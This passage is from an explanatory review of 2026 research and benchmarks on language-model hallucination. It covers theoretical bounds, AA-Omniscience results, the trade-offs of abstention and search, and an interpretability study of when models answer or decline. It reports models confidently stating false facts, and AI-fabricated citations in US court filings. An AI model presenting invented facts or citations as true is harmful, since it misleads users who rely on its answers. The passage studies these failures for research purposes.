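Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the other half of the theory, they deliberately made a model less calibrated by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition presumably made the model more likely to generate facts it had learned well and less likely to generate anything unfamiliar.

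The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples early in training helped them, but only by 8% to 10%. Since GPT-2's design is closer to that of current chatbots, the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what developers could achieve today. (Kalai and Vempala were the journal's reviewers for this paper, so it had expert readers but not disinterested ones.)

Testing this directly on a leading commercial model would require counting how often each fact appears in its training data, which developers rarely publish. The evidence so far supports the direction of the effect, but doesn't establish a particular hallucination rate for the models people use.

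### Can a model write anything new?

The theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that bad calibration is not enough under most of the same assumptions. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If the data is entirely true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because a false statement can't have come from the data.

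Conversely, a model that innovates will almost always hallucinate if few of the unseen statements are true. Suppose at most *K* statements are true, *U* statements are absent from the data, and each absent statement is equally likely to be true. A new statement then has at most a *K*/*U* chance of being true. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, that is at most 0.1%, so a model that innovates hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9%. This is why Das and Srivastava call innovation "an almost characterization" of hallucination.

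They also bound the rate. For any probability *q* between *K*/*U* and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − *q*:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*qU*)).

With the same numbers and *q* = 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new output is false. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so more data helps only if it makes the model innovate less. A model can still avoid inventing facts by abstaining. If it repeats facts from its data and otherwise says "I don't know", it does not innovate, provided that this phrase is also in the data.

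The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but wrong for anything a model can work out. Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle how much this matters. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. But a text can fail because it is gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about false facts.

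Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the assumption leaves almost no room for discovery. Models do make discoveries. In July 2026, for example, a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each frontier statement has a probability *r* of being true, a model that writes frontier statements should produce *r*/(1 − *r*) discoveries for every hallucination. That ratio is one when *r* is 50% and nine when *r* is 90%.

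To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this rate rose, the models more often found the right formula for materials first recorded after the training data was collected. On held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the rate rose.

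This is evidence for the singleton prediction in a much more capable model than GPT-2, although here a singleton is a combination of elements instead of a single fact. A proposal also counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula exactly, so some proposals counted as wrong may have been valid materials. Still, the result suggests that a model trained never to go beyond its data would lose some true answers along with the false ones.

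### Too little memory

Missing data can't explain why a model invents the title of an article it has read about many times. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proposes that models also invent facts because they have too little memory for the facts they have seen. To isolate this cause, Guo and Li assume that the model has seen every fact and only has to distinguish facts from all other claims, which it could do perfectly with enough memory.

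Suppose 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit codes are genuine, and a model must give each code a confidence score. Storing the genuine codes exactly would take about 31 bits per code. With only 10 bits per code, the model must make some errors. Guo and Li prove that under log-loss, the standard penalty in training, the best strategy is to give the same high confidence to every genuine code and a small share of the false ones, and zero to all the other false codes. This works better than forgetting some of the genuine codes or being unsure about all of them.

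A program could do something similar by storing a short fingerprint of each code and accepting any code that matches. With *b* bits of memory per fact, the share of false claims that the model accepts is

*q* = 1/2ᵇ.

With ten bits, the model accepts 1 in 1,024 false codes, or nearly 10 billion in total. A person who checks one random false code would rarely see the model accept it. But if the model generated a code by picking at random from all those it accepts, it would be right only about once in a million attempts.

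This result partly survives abstention. Raising the confidence that the model needs before it answers doesn't help, because the accepted false codes have exactly the same score as the genuine ones. Training can do better by making the model give up some true answers and use the memory to reject more false ones. If it declines a share *d* of genuine codes and accepts a share *a* of false ones, the memory it needs per fact is at least

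(1 − *d*) log₂((1 − *d*)/*a*) + *d* log₂(*d*/(1 − *a*)) bits.

With 10 bits per fact, the best possible results are:

| Genuine codes the model declines | False codes it accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 20% | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 4.2 million |

Guo and Li correctly emphasize that, in an unlimited universe of claims, the last column never reaches zero unless the model declines everything or has unlimited memory. But their formula also shows that declining half the genuine codes cuts false acceptances by a factor of about 4,000. For a finite set of codes, enough memory would eliminate them.

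Their experiments suggest that trained networks behave roughly as the theory predicts. Small transformers learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters but also gave high confidence to some false strings. In the model with about one parameter per string, the scores carried only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. When the researchers adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained open model, to recognize 13-digit codes or real ISBNs (book numbers), the excess was 14% to 22%. Putting more weight on recognizing the genuine strings during training made the small models accept many more false ones.

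These models judged claims that someone else supplied, whereas a chatbot writes its own. It is also unclear how limited memory is in a leading model, which has vastly more parameters. Guo and Li argue that the space for arbitrary facts can still be small, because training discourages pure memorization and because language and reasoning take up room in the same weights, but they don't measure this in a large model. Retrieval avoids the limit because the facts no longer have to fit into the weights.

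## How far have search and abstention reduced hallucination?

The two practical ways to stop a model from inventing facts are to train it to abstain and to let it search. Google's models started abstaining much more often in 2026, and their hallucination rates fell steeply as a result. Anthropic's strongest model still answers nearly everything, and makes fewer mistakes mainly because it has learned more facts. Search helps with facts a model never learned, but the model can still misreport the page it finds.

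### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The lowest hallucination rate for a leading model is 4.2%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had this rate on AA-Omniscience in early November, and describes it as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. But the benchmark calculates the rate as a share of only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

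The 4.2% figure also seems to apply to only one reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort. For high effort, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, so the 4.2% and the 58% shouldn't be quoted together. For the 4.2% result, Voss reports only that the model got at least 45% of the questions right. If so, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

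More reasoning went with a higher hallucination rate, which is a little surprising. One possible explanation is that a model that searches its own knowledge for longer finds plausible answers to some questions it would otherwise have declined, and some of those answers are wrong.

These results come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions were almost identical, so there is no sign that models did well by memorizing published questions. The first three rows of the table give answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis didn't publish every figure here, but the missing ones can be calculated from the main score (correct minus wrong).

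| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | About 57% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 13% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Main score | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.) OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 50%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

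Fable 5.2 has the best main score in the table but also the worst hallucination rate. It answers 79 questions in 100 correctly, and it gets more than half of the other 21 wrong instead of declining to answer. Carbon attempts far fewer questions, but its answers are about half as likely to be wrong as Fable 5.2's.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The main score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 wins easily. Fable 5.2 and Carbon would tie at a penalty of about three points, and Carbon would score higher than Fable 5.2 above that. At nine points, Argon would beat both, even though it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

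### Knowing more or declining more?

Every reply on this benchmark is correct, wrong, or declined (counting partial answers as declined). Any fall in wrong answers therefore equals the rise in correct answers plus the rise in declined ones, so we can calculate how much each contributed.

The next table compares three Google models on the first version of the benchmark. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The row for declined answers is again a calculation.

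| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | 41 | 22 | 8 |
| Declined or partly answered | 5 | 23 | 42 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | About 49% | 15% |

Between the first model and the last, wrong answers fell by 33 per 100 questions and declined answers rose by 37. Correct answers went down slightly. On these questions, then, the whole improvement came from abstention. This doesn't mean that Argon knows less than Gemini 3 Pro, since it may know answers that it doesn't give. (Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56%, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

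OpenAI's improvement was more mixed. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, got 57 of every 100 questions right and 37 wrong. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum setting, got 63 right and about 19 wrong on the same version of the benchmark. Wrong answers fell by about 18 per 100 questions, while correct answers rose by six and abstentions by about 12, so abstaining more accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in wrong answers.

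Anthropic's latest improvement seems to have come from the model knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 right and 24 wrong, and declined 9. Fable 5.2 got 79 right and 12 wrong, and also declined 9, so wrong answers halved while abstentions stayed the same. The two models took different versions of the test, which makes the comparison less exact. But the rise in accuracy is probably real, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

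Changing the questions matters a good deal for other comparisons. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% at the end of September and 4% a month later, on the new version of the questions. On a chart, that would look like a large improvement in what is supposedly the same model. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%.

One possible reason is a corrected answer key, since Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Fixing the key would help Argon much more than a model that guesses often, because Argon makes few mistakes of its own. This is only a guess, because Artificial Analysis doesn't break the change down, and the new mix of questions may also have mattered.

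Hallucination is still clearly falling overall. When *AA-Omniscience* came out in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested gave more correct answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best main score, at 13. The best score on the same version rose to 33 in spring 2026 and to 44 in September, when GPT-6 Astra ranked first. These scores come from the best models, and cheaper or older ones that people still use may score far lower.

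### What abstention costs

A model that declines to answer sometimes withholds an answer it would have got right. A benchmark can't count these withheld answers directly, but we can estimate them roughly from the Google results. Out of every 100 questions, Argon declined 19 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave 14 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. If Argon knows at least as much as the older model, it lost roughly one correct answer for every three mistakes it avoided.

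The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro lost correct answers at a somewhat higher rate, about one for every two wrong answers it removed. That rate can be much higher when a model is cautious about a whole subject, as GPT-6 Astra was with the recent financial questions from Li and colleagues.

According to Voss, the marketing firm First Page Sage found that AI platforms that declined more often hallucinated less overall. That fits the figures above, but a customer can't tell from it whether a platform could have answered the questions it declined.

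Developers now have a stronger reason to care about abstention. Kalai and colleagues complained that the best-known leaderboards gave almost no credit for it, but Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives some. According to the index's methodology page, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%.

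The index can fall when a model learns more, because its hallucination rate can rise. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of them ones it now declines, and nothing else changed. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points. For a model with very few wrong answers, like Argon, the same improvement would raise the index.

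### Inside the decision to answer or abstain

Ideally, a model would decline only the questions it would get wrong. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of ten open models to see why models often fail to do this. The ten models have 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and come from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

The study mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no good answer. Some of these are about things nobody knows. Others come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or need a document that the researchers have removed. Nguyen and colleagues call it an unsupported commitment when a model answers such a question anyway.

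Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Some tokens tend to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence," and the researchers treat all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculate

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched what the models wrote 97.6% of the time, so it nearly always predicts whether a model will answer before the model writes its first word.

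In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce the margin by attaching an adjustable control to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the two kinds of component that make up a transformer. They first trained the controls to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the controls toward fully open, and in a separate run toward fully shut. Most controls moved as pushed. The components whose controls resisted, typically about 5% of the total, were the ones that mattered to the decision.

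Within this small group, the components that favor answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. By the time the later ones act, the margin has often grown too large for them to reverse. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B ended with a margin of +3.25 on a question with no answer, despite a late push toward abstention.

An obvious remedy would be to strengthen the late components. The researchers tried this, and also trained a small classifier that reads the contribution of each component separately and decides whether the model should answer. These are averages across the ten models:

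| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Default margin | 30% | 32% |
| Abstaining components strengthened | 20% | 42% |
| Answering components strengthened | 42% | 21% |
| Classifier | About 25% | 13% |

Strengthening either group of components reduces one type of error but increases the other. The classifier reduced both and raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%.

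Most of that gain has little to do with hallucination, however. The paper gives the share of answerable questions declined, which fell from 32% to 12.7%. The 25% in the table is a calculation from the overall accuracy, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of question. On that calculation, the classifier removed about 60% of the needless abstentions but only about a sixth of the unsupported answers. It makes the models more useful, and only somewhat more honest about what they can't answer. (A different threshold could shift the balance.)

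The new classifier's accuracy depends on which components it reads. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components made the correct decision 69.4% of the time, no better than the default. But HaMI, an existing method that reads the model's full hidden state, averaged 79.2%, two points below the new classifier. The main contribution is an explanation of how the decision goes wrong, and the practical gain over earlier detectors is small.

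The method also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, improving decisions by 6.3 points on new sets of questions, though both models are still small compared with the leading ones. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that they studied only unanswerable questions, whereas every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer, as does a question about a stranger's birthday. The study doesn't establish that the same components are at fault when a model has forgotten a fact or never learned it.

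### What search changes

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search, so its rates measure how models answer from memory. In a chatbot that can search, a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up instead of replying "I don't know." Declining to answer from memory is then much less of a drawback, and a different kind of model performs best.

Suppose each model searched whenever it would otherwise decline to answer, and that 90% of searches produced a right answer and the rest a wrong one. Fable 5.2 would search for only 9 questions in 100 and get about 87 right and 13 wrong. Carbon would search for 37 and get about 92 right and 8 wrong. The model that knows less would do better, because its remaining errors are mostly on questions it had a chance to check. But if searches produced a right answer less than about 75% of the time, Fable 5.2 would again give more correct answers,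 and GPT-6 Astra scored only 74.5% with web access on LiveSearch's changing financial questions.

Search comes close to solving the problem for simple, stable facts, as the nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified suggest. Longer answers with citations are much harder. On HalluHard, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60% to about 30%, the lowest rate Fan and colleagues reported.

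Search can increase a model's measured hallucination rate, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on HalluHard in July 2026. The benchmark's rate excludes abstentions, so one possible reason is that search results lead a model to make detailed claims where it would otherwise have said little. A detailed claim with a citation contains more that the grader can mark wrong.

Search can fail at several points, and the first is that the model may not search at all. The model usually decides whether to look something up, and it has little reason to when it is confident in its answer. This is a serious weakness for outdated facts, because models are often confident in stale answers. A model that is confident Tim Cook runs Apple may never check, unless its instructions tell it to search for the current holder of any position.

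If the model does search, it may find an old page and treat it as current, as Copilot did with the 2023 article about NATO. It may also rely on the previews in the search results without opening the pages, or cite the right page but give an outdated answer from memory.

The last step is to report what the page contains, and models make errors here even when no search is involved. Voss cites July 2026 figures from Vectara, a company that tests how faithfully models summarize a given document. The hallucination rates were 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4. These tests are about as easy as retrieval gets, because the model is given the whole source and doesn't have to choose among conflicting pages.

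Citations make such errors easier to catch, but only if readers open them. On the three lowest-ranked platforms in First Page Sage's study, the citation error rate was higher than the overall hallucination rate, so a reader who took a link as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Many more lawyers now use language models and courts have learned to look for fabricated citations, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse. But a single search should catch a fabricated case, which suggests that many people still use these systems without search or don't check the results.

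### Is a low error rate the same as reliability?

Most hallucination rates are averages over many different questions, each asked once. They don't show whether a model that answers a question correctly will do so again when the question is repeated later or reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

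The exam, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score credits a family only if the model succeeds consistently across related prompts and repeated attempts.

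The best of the 18 models passed 92.4% of the families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas also writes that even this model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but that figure is the share of families it failed. On single attempts, the top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right, failing between one in 25 and one in 50.

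Those five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, and the weakest got 80.5%. Yet each could solve at least one item in every family. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy hides inconsistency.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the drop. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will be right four times in a row with a probability of

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92.

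If accuracy on each try is 96%, the chance of getting all four right is 85%. A fall from 98% to about 92% is roughly what a 2% error rate and four chances to fail would produce, so it doesn't have to mean that the model is especially weak on reworded questions. The result still matters to users. A model that carries out a task in 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that ruins the result, would finish correctly only about 67% of the time.

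The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy questions. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. With only 136 families, a gap of a few points between two leading models could be due to chance.

It also mostly tests visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, rather than factual knowledge. Extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has hallucinated in the broad sense, because it has stated something false as if it were true. But the mistake wasn't caused by missing training data or a fact that had changed, and a web search wouldn't have helped.

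The exam is therefore indirect evidence about the factual errors in the other tests. AA-Omniscience, for example, runs each question only once, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2's 79% could include many questions it would get wrong on a second attempt, and it may usually get right some of the questions it missed. Repeating the questions would help separate unstable guesses from stable beliefs, but a model that confidently gives the same outdated name every time would still look consistent.
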